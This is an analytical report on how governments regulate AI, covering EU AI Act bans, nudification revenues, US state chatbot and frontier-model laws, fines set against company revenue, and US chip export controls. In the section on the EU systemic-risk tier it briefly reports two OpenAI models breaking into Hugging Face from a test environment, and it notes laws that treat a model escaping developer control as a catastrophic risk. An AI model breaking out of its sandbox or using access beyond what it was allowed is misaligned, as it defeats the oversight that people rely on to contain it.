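Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, looked beyond the United States and tried to measure enforcement. Franklin chose 21 prominent instruments and scored each against 29 risks. The instruments include the EU AI Act, a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, companies' own safety policies, and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety.

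A score of 0 means the instrument doesn't mention the risk, and 1 means it acknowledges the risk but does nothing about it. A score of 2 requires specific provisions or recommended practices, and 3 requires provisions backed by enforcement, such as audits, penalties or licences. The average across all 609 combinations was 0.64.

Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories. Of the 168 combinations of instrument and category, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, and only 2% reached 3. Almost all the enforced provisions were in the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

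Alignment and control, which covers keeping AI systems acting as people intend, had the highest category average, at 1.04, so the averages don't suggest that governments and companies ignore the dangers of powerful models. Economic and systemic risks had the lowest average, at 0.30, which agrees with the thin coverage of economic risks in Hung and colleagues' data. Franklin argues that rules follow what institutions already know how to do rather than the size of the risk.

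Voluntary commitments raise some of these averages, however. Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 for alignment and control and 2.3 for security and conflict, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3 and 0.5. A company can write detailed safety procedures into its own policy and later change them, so a high score for that policy is weak evidence of what the law covers.

The low overall average is also less alarming than it looks. An excellent law that covered only one risk and enforced its rules would score 3 on that risk and 0 on the other 28, averaging 0.10. If one of the 21 instruments banned a dangerous activity outright and the other 20 never mentioned it, that risk would average only 0.14. To check whether a country has a binding limit on a risk, it is more useful to look at the best score among the laws that apply there than at the average across all 21 instruments.

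The scores are Franklin's own judgments. Franklin published them with the excerpts and reasoning behind them, so others can check them, but did not report having a second person score the same texts independently. Scorers could disagree about whether a text only acknowledges a risk or also makes provisions for it, and changing a few of the included instruments would also change the average.

### Which claims coverage can test

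None of these studies can test the placement claim, because they don't measure cost. Except for Franklin's enforcement score, they measure how much a document contains rather than how strictly it limits anyone. Their categories are also too broad. For example, "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" groups nudification apps, which earn little, with the misuse of popular general-purpose chatbots, which earn a lot.

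Coverage data can help test the omission claim by showing where to look for missing limits. Concentration of power is the clearest candidate among the risks that experts rated most severe, because only one of 684 documents covers it in detail. Concluding that no binding limit exists would still require checking competition law, state law and other general rules. A high document count is even weaker evidence about whether binding limits exist, since all 123 documents that mention dangerous capabilities could be studies, strategies and failed bills. The review of enacted law supports the omission claim more firmly, but it covers only Congress up to March 2025.

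Coverage data can't test the claim that the rules have little effect, because these studies record what governments and companies wrote, not what people were doing.

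## Which AI uses have governments banned or restricted, and what were those uses worth?

While Congress mostly commissioned studies, the European Union began to ban particular uses of AI. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, though according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, penalties for breaking them became available only in August 2025. The ninth, which covers nudification and AI-made child abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

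### Manipulation and social scoring

Two of the bans deal with manipulation. One covers AI that influences people through deliberately deceptive techniques or signals they can't consciously perceive, and the other covers AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty. Both apply only if the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Ordinary lawful advertising doesn't in itself count as manipulation, according to the law's preamble, which is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*.

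A ban can apply to some chatbots but not others. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treat a humanlike chatbot as potentially exploitative if it fosters unhealthy emotional attachment in children. A companion chatbot that only keeps its users engaged is lawful if serious harm is unlikely.

Some practices these two bans forbid were already happening in Europe, and some were already illegal. The guidelines cite insurers that charge poorer customers more for the same cover, and mention that the EU's insurance supervisor had already issued a statement against some unfair pricing. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive selling, with or without AI. The AI Act adds the most protection outside ordinary selling, because it protects people who aren't consumers and covers psychological and physical harm as well as financial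 loss.

The ban on social scoring is narrower than its name suggests. It applies when an AI system scores people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to treatment that harms them disproportionately or in an unrelated part of life. A city that used such scores to withdraw benefits from residents who returned library books late would break it. The ban also covers companies, but creditworthiness assessments, insurance risk scoring and fraud detection remain lawful if they use relevant data and proportionate safeguards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

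European governments had used systems much like the ones this ban describes. One of the guidelines' examples closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In the example, a tax authority scores parents for fraud using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops their benefits and demands repayment, which drives many families into debt. Another resembles a Polish system that scored unemployed people to decide what help they would get. The harm was serious, but both countries had acted before the AI Act existed. A Dutch court ruled a related risk-scoring system, SyRI, unlawful in 2020, and Poland abandoned its system on constitutional grounds.

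### Faces and emotions

The AI Act also bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Clearview AI, the best-known company to do this, harvested billions of faces. The Dutch data protection authority had already fined it €30.5 million in 2024 under the EU's general privacy law, without relying on the AI Act, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices and Compliance Guide 2026*.

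CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explains that the ban doesn't stop companies from scraping faces to train models that generate pictures of fictitious people. This protects a much larger business than Clearview's, because image generators learn from enormous collections of pictures. Those collections can also cause harm. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study of how people make and spread sexual fakes, reports that nudification tools are typically built on general image generators. Researchers have found pornography, images shared without consent and child abuse material in some of the datasets used to train such generators.

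Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. CMS gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to infer its employees' emotions. The same call centre may be able to analyse its customers' emotions, which the European Commission's guidelines treat as lawful persuasion if the company does it openly and to improve its service. It is unclear how many European employers monitored emotions before 2025 or how much vendors earned from it.

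A related ban prohibits using biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. It exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including for police work. As with emotion recognition, the size of the market before the ban is unknown.

### Police uses

The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person or an assessment of their personality. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban also appears to exclude software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries, because it covers only predictions about people.

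The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places works more like a licensing requirement. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Their country must first pass a law that allows this, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

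The rule doesn't cover searches of recorded footage or face scanning by shops and stadiums for their own purposes, which other EU rules govern. The loss from what it does forbid is hard to measure in revenue because it falls mainly on police investigations. The exceptions allow the uses that police would probably miss most. The harm from the banned uses is also hard to measure. The Act's preamble mentions biased results and a feeling of constant surveillance that could discourage people from joining protests.

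### Nudification in Europe

The ninth ban, which the EU added in its July 2026 amendments, covers video and audio as well as still images. Cartoons are exempt, as are edits that don't expose more of the body or change the sexual act shown, such as brightening an existing nude photograph. The EU wrote a separate ban for child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for police investigations and for testing whether a system's safeguards work.

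The ban covers companies that sell nudification tools, or general tools without adequate safeguards, and users who make the forbidden material on purpose. The AI Act calls the users it regulates "deployers", and the consolidated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices* excludes personal, non-professional activity from that definition. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph may therefore fall outside the Act, which would leave the case to national criminal law.

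In *5Rights’ Coalition help secure EU ban on nudifying AI but gaps remain*, the head of EU affairs at 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, said that nudifying systems have no purpose except to exploit women and children. If that is right, society loses almost nothing of value from the EU ban, which would be justified even if the harm were modest.

The harm appears substantial from the available figures. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Many were replies to pictures that women had posted of themselves, in threads of increasingly vulgar requests. The institute concludes that users want to control and humiliate women as well as to see sexual images. AlgorithmWatch's policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (2026)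 warns of a "silencing effect" that keeps women out of democratic debate. In the Spanish survey, one in five young people reported being targeted as minors. This figure relies on their own accounts, but the real share could be several times lower and still include a great many children.

### What nudification earned

The estimate of $36 million a year for 85 websites is the best revenue figure for any use in Article 5, but it covers only part of the trade. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites in March 2026, with a combined average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month. The 181 include some general face-swap and photo-editing tools, so not every visitor came to undress someone in a photo. Many sites offer a few free images, then charge 10 to 50 cents per image or $10 to $20 a month.

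Phone apps bring in more money. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women or put them in minimal clothing. Because 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in lifetime revenue, or about 17 cents per download. These totals overstate the value of nudification because many of the apps were ordinary video or face-swap tools that did not block such requests.

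The ban may cost the makers of such general tools very little. One of the 64 was a dress-up app from a Polish company, with more than 10 million downloads and revenue of just over $100,000. When the investigators told the company that its app could produce nudes, it released an Android version with stronger filters within days. The company could still sell everything except the sexual images.

The ban threatens the whole business of a site that sells only nudification. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One such fine would equal roughly a year's revenue from all 85 websites combined, but to collect it a regulator would have to find the owners and make them pay.

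That may be difficult. Some sites accept cards but convert the payment to cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for banks to spot and block. British law has required pornography sites to check their visitors' ages since July 2025. In April 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach 163 nudification sites from Britain. Only two checked ages, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying that they were adults, and 100 did nothing. Some EU countries aren't ready to enforce the new ban either. Days before it took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

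The sites do depend on large companies that regulators can reach. Lakatos found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 websites, and that 53 let users sign in with Google. Pressure on such companies has had mixed results. Apple and Google removed dozens of apps after the January investigation, and by June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue no longer found nudification apps when it searched either store. Websites have been harder to remove. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that ten of the top sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Removing advertisements would probably not reduce traffic much, because more than half of visits to the ten most popular sites come from people who go there directly.

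### Grok and Indonesia

Grok's owners restricted it before the EU passed its ban. On 9 January 2026, after a public outcry, they limited image editing to paying users, and on 14 January they added safeguards against undressing people. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still counted about 33,000 such requests in February and 15,000 in March, though Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling them. By then British, European and Californian authorities had opened investigations. The change can't be credited to the ban, but the ban may make it harder for Grok or a competitor to allow such edits in future.

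Indonesia was the first country to block Grok entirely over the sexual images, according to the Tech Transparency Project. Its users lost far more than they would have under a ban on undressing people, because they also lost everything else they used the chatbot for. Governments do therefore sometimes act against well-known products, although blocking a foreign company's chatbot has fewer domestic downsides for a government than blocking a local one would.

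### Deepfakes in American law

American law mostly targets people who share sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people) and the platforms that host them, whereas the EU ban targets the tools. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* gives 19 May 2026 as the start date for the removal duty. The duty binds some of the world's richest companies, but they give up very little because most large platforms already prohibited such images.

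States acted earlier. In 2019 Virginia extended its ban on sharing intimate images without consent to cover fake images, and Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election to influence the result. Newer laws also protect people's commercial interest in their own voice and likeness. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) reports that California enacted several bills on chatbots and "digital replicas" in 2026.

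The Texas law restricts a use that earns almost nothing directly, since people fake a candidate's speech to win votes rather than to sell the video. Any harm from the law would be to political speech, and revenue would measure that harm poorly, much as it does for police investigations.

### Companion chatbots in twelve states

Chatbots have become one of the main subjects of state AI law. Between 2023 and 2025, 14 states enacted 27 AI laws affecting private companies, according to a count by the Future of Privacy Forum. In 2025, five states passed laws specifically on chatbots, while California and New York passed laws on frontier models. In 2026, legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills, according to the Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

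By September 2026 twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing and often personal conversations with their users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares these laws. Of the twelve states, only California and New York are among the five with chatbot laws from 2025, so the other ten companion laws appear to date from 2026. At least eight other laws deal only with mental health chatbots. These totals depend on definitions, because Nevada and Illinois have mental health chatbot laws but aren't among those five states.

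All twelve companion laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer users who show those signs to help. Ten of the laws, all but New York's and Rhode Island's, add protections for children. These vary, but they generally require reasonable measures to block sexual content, give parents controls, and stop the chatbot from discouraging children from seeking help from adults. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

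Most of these rules impose disclosure and safety duties rather than bans. Connecticut goes further and forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot can engage in certain harmful interactions. This would effectively ban minors from the product of any company that can't rule out those interactions.

Many of these laws restrict tricks that maximise engagement, such as giving children points or rewards for continuing to chat. Apps that sell subscriptions or advertising have a financial interest in such tricks, so restricting them costs companies more than requiring a notice at the top of the screen. CCIA complains that differences between state laws could raise compliance costs further.

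The laws affect large companies as well as small companion apps. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, which seems to include general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The laws put only a small part of those companies' revenue at risk, since an adult planning a holiday with a chatbot would hardly notice them. Every state except Hawaii also exempts chatbots used for business purposes, and much of these companies' revenue comes from business customers.

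### Value and harm side by side

| Use | Strictest rule | Value before the rule | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation (EU) | Ban | Unknown; ordinary advertising stays lawful | Insurance supervisor's objections to unfair pricing |
| Social scoring (EU) | Ban | Government systems, so little or no revenue | Dutch families pushed into debt |
| Untargeted face scraping (EU) | Ban | Clearview's business; revenue unknown | Billions of faces collected; €30.5 million privacy fine |
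| Emotion recognition at work and school (EU) | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons | Unknown | Mainly arguments about rights |
| Deducing race, religion or politics from biometric data (EU) | Ban | Unknown | Mainly arguments about rights |
| Predicting crime from profiles alone (EU) | Ban | Unknown; buyers would be mainly police | Mainly arguments about rights |
| Live facial recognition by police (EU) | Licence for listed purposes | Help with investigations | Risk of biased results and deterred protest |
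| Nudification (EU) | Ban; safety duties for general tools | About $36 million a year for 85 websites; $117 million over the lifetime of 64 apps, including lawful uses | One in five young people in a Spanish survey |
| AI-made child abuse material (EU) | Ban | No lawful market | Sexual exploitation of children |
| Sharing sexual deepfakes (US) | Crime; removal duty for platforms | Little for platforms that already prohibited it | Same as for nudification |
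| Election deepfakes (Texas) | Crime within 30 days of a vote | Political rather than commercial | Risk of deceived voters |
| Grok (Indonesia) | Block on the whole chatbot | All of its uses in the country | Sexual images of women and children |
| Companion chatbots (12 US states) | Disclosure and safety duties; partial ban for minors in Connecticut | A small part of a very large chatbot market | Reported self-harm cases |

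The claim that bans have little effect fits social scoring and face scraping best. Both practices had occurred in Europe before the AI Act banned them, but courts or regulators had already acted against them under older laws. The bans may still add something, because they apply to companies that sell such systems as well as to those that use them, so a regulator can step in before anyone is scored or has their face scraped. Future victims also do not have to prove that a general privacy or equality law covers their case.

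Nudification was too widespread to fit the claim that bans have little effect, but it does fit the idea that bans fall on uses that can be restricted with little loss. Such a use can still do enormous harm, and banning it can then prevent much harm while giving up little. Similarly, a well-guarded park on land with no commercial value would be worthwhile if poachers had been shooting endangered animals there, and calling the park residual would not be a serious criticism.

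The chatbot laws are a better counterexample because they apply to popular products from large companies, but their effect depends on what those companies were already doing. A developer that already refers suicidal users to a helpline and labels its chatbot as an AI would have to change little to comply with New York's law, which has no special protections for children. Connecticut's law might require the same developer to redesign its product for minors or stop offering it to them.

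Some of the EU's exceptions fit the claim that regulation targets cheap-to-restrict uses better than its bans do. The EU bans companies from scraping faces to build a recognition database, but not to train an image generator. It bans them from using AI to read their employees' emotions, but may allow them to read their customers'. Welfare offices may not score people on irrelevant parts of their lives, while banks and insurers can still score them on relevant ones. In each case the law is stricter on the use that probably earns less. But the risks differ too, because an image generator that invents faces doesn't identify anyone, and a customer can end a call more easily than an employee can leave a job. The AI Act also regulates some of the more lucrative uses, listing credit scoring and emotion recognition as high-risk.

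## What does the law require of the most capable AI models?

Some laws apply to the most capable AI models, whatever people use them for. Most identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. South Korea and the three American states with such laws (California, New York and Illinois) set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. China has no compute threshold, and its rules cover almost any chatbot or image generator that a company offers to the public.

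The table shows the law as of December 2026. Where a law has lighter duties for smaller companies or models, the table gives the heavier ones.

| Law | What it covers | Strictness | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others that the Commission designates | Safety duties, with a power to withdraw models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
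| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations from companies with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure, plus safety duties that the company writes itself | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 |
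| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Systems at or above 10²⁶ operations that meet two further tests | Safety duties | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| China, generative AI measures | Public services that could influence opinion | Licence, in practice | Set by other laws, up to 5% of turnover for misusing personal data | August 2023 |

### The EU's systemic-risk tier

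The AI Act places some duties on the provider of every general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider must document the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission counts a company as a provider whether or not it charges for the model, so the rules also cover free models. However, providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk tier are exempt from some of the paperwork.

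The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. It defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most powerful capabilities and could significantly affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). Companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. They can then argue that its particular characteristics make it safer than its size suggests, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

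Providers in this tier must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they would find unacceptable and promise not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it, though the Commission's AI Office can challenge the level they choose.

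Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under *Article 93*, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that fails to comply. It can also accept a provider's promise to reduce a risk and make that promise legally binding.

The EU can take a model off its market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release, but the AI Act doesn't require the company to wait for the result. Article 93 also doesn't mention an order to stop training.

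The law is less clear about models that a company doesn't release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for other people, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model used only for research inside the company may not fit that description, but it can still do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

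Enforcement has started slowly. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August. A small office can still make a credible threat if it concentrates on a few companies, and not many companies train models of this size. But the office has to find a problem before it can use its power to withdraw a model, and the companies know far more about their models than it does.

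### Three state laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies above both thresholds to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve something like a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control.

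Before they release a new model, these companies must publish a report that summarises their risk assessment. They have 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, which the EU does not clearly require.

SB 53 lets each company decide what limits to put in its framework. One company could promise to hold back any model that gives useful help with biological weapons, while another could promise only to "consider" the results of its tests. But once a company publishes its framework, the law requires the company to follow it. The company can weaken the framework later, but it must publish the change and justify it.

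SB 53 may not change much for the largest developers in the short run. Many of them had already promised, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish the kind of framework it requires, and several had done so before it passed. The law mainly prevents them from quietly abandoning or ignoring those promises. That could matter a great deal if competition gets fiercer, but hardly at all if they would have kept their promises anyway.

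New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois passed its law in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper says in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires an audit. Illinois's whistleblower rules and a duty to file a disclosure with the state start in 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

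The audit is the most demanding part of the three laws. Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Companies must give them unredacted documents, then publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditors' report.

News coverage, such as the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, describes these as safety audits of models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they only check whether the company complied with the law's framework requirements. An auditor could find that a company had fully followed a weak framework. But an audit should catch a company that publishes a strong framework and then skips the tests, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to detect.

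None of these laws requires a company to get a state's permission before it trains or releases a model. But they apply in three states that together make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to lawmakers' estimates reported by Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. Developers usually sell the same models in every state, so Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws together "essentially a national framework".

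One argument for requiring only transparency is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, regards transparency as the right starting point for this reason. A rule written in 2023 about the dangerous abilities of that year's models would be badly out of date by now. The argument is weaker against a general duty to keep risk low, such as the EU's, because that duty doesn't name particular abilities or tests.

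Lawmakers deliberately put the heaviest duties on the companies with the most revenue by setting a $500 million threshold, which doesn't fit well with the idea that regulation avoids restricting businesses that make a lot of money. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and revenue below the threshold could train a very capable model without having to publish a framework.

### South Korea and China

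South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety rules apply to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced techniques, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a process for monitoring and responding to accidents.

These are real safety duties, but the penalty for violating them is very small. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The order might matter more than the fine, especially to a company that depends on government contracts, but the law does not require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model.

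China is stricter about release. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators test the service's answers before allowing it to launch, so in practice this amounts to a licence. If a company breaks the measures, the authorities can suspend its service. The measures set no fines of their own but refer to other laws for penalties, the harshest of which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious misuse of personal data.

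The Chinese licence is evidence against the claim that regulation concentrates on uses that are cheap to restrict, because it applies to popular and commercially central products. But it doesn't show that China restricts the most dangerous capabilities. The assessment mainly covers a service's output, including content that the government considers politically subversive, discrimination, and breaches of privacy, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could pass. The measures also exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the public, so a company doesn't need the licence to train a model.

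### Minutes of revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $12 million an hour, based on You and Bye's estimate of $105 billion in combined annualized revenue. At that rate, they earn enough to pay California's maximum fine for one violation in about five minutes, the $3 million maximum in New York or Illinois in 15 minutes, and South Korea's maximum in six seconds. The state fines would be a larger share of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, but even $3 million is only 0.6% of that revenue.

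A company can commit more than one violation, so its total fines could be larger. A company fined for hiding a safety incident might also lose customers. Even so, a $1 million fine would give a company little financial reason to hold back a new model that it expected to earn billions.

The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of $105 billion, or about $3.2 billion. The Commission calculates the fine from the previous financial year's revenue, which favours companies that are growing fast. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is only 1% of its current revenue. Losing access to the EU market would be far worse. Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion a year, a fifth of it from the EU. The largest fine would be about $1.5 billion, while a recall that stopped its EU business for a year would cost it $10 billion in revenue. Most recalls would cost less, since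 customers could often switch to one of the company's older models.

Compliance is cheap relative to the cost of building a model or a large company's revenue. The Future Society estimated that complying with an early version of the EU rules would cost at most 1.34% of the capital needed to build a model, or $13.4 million for a model that cost $1 billion. The final rules may cost more to comply with. But if a company with $50 billion in revenue hired 200 extra safety researchers at $500,000 each, the total of $100 million would be 0.2% of its revenue.

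If a new model would raise that company's revenue by 10%, each month of waiting for approval would cost it about $417 million, or four times the yearly bill for the 200 researchers. This delay is the main commercial difference between a licence and a safety duty. For frontier models, Europe and the American states have chosen the safety duty, which is cheaper for companies. That fits the claim that regulation concentrates on what is cheap to restrict, although a slow or badly designed licence could also do little for safety.

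### The controls on chips

American export controls are the strongest evidence that governments do restrict profitable parts of AI. Nvidia, an American company and one of the most valuable in the world, designs most of the specialised chips used to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, has tried to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier AI.

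The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries, because the chips did not have to enter China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

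Under the rule, exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies if the companies are from Macau, Russia or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face export restrictions.

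The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these would take about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit would therefore find it very hard to train a frontier model in one data centre. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so the company could not avoid the limit by linking several smaller ones.

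This licensing rule affects training much more directly than anything in the EU or state laws, because it can keep a developer from getting the computing power it needs. Those laws mostly cover what a developer must do once it has that power.

### Who pays for the chip controls?

Much of the burden falls on foreign buyers. Chinese developers lose computing power, and the data centres that rent it to them lose customers. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor, though it still needs a licence to serve Chinese customers above the limit.

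Nvidia had already told its foreign cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). After the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly stopped delivering AI chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026), which describes the halt, also reports that server makers including the American companies Dell and Supermicro were told to suspend shipments.

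American sellers therefore lose business too. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data centre computing in China in its forecast for the quarter after the rule, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). China accounted for about 13% of the company's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. The same share today would be worth around $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year. Even a tenth of that annual figure would be almost 190 times the estimated revenue of the 85 nudification websites.

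The true loss is probably well below $68 billion. When customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it can sell the chips it can't sell in China to someone else. The Chinese government has also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's products, so Nvidia would have lost some of the revenue even without American controls. The company has kept growing under the controls, reporting revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. A restriction can have a high opportunity cost even when the seller is doing well, but it's easier for a government to impose one on a booming industry.

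The controls have hurt Nvidia in other ways. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's board then set up a permanent committee on national security and export controls. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese analyst who predicted that the committee would make the company restrict itself and gradually lose its edge. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in that conclusion.

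Cost has still influenced how strict the controls are. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. One condition was that American customers had enough chips first. Diplomacy also mattered. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

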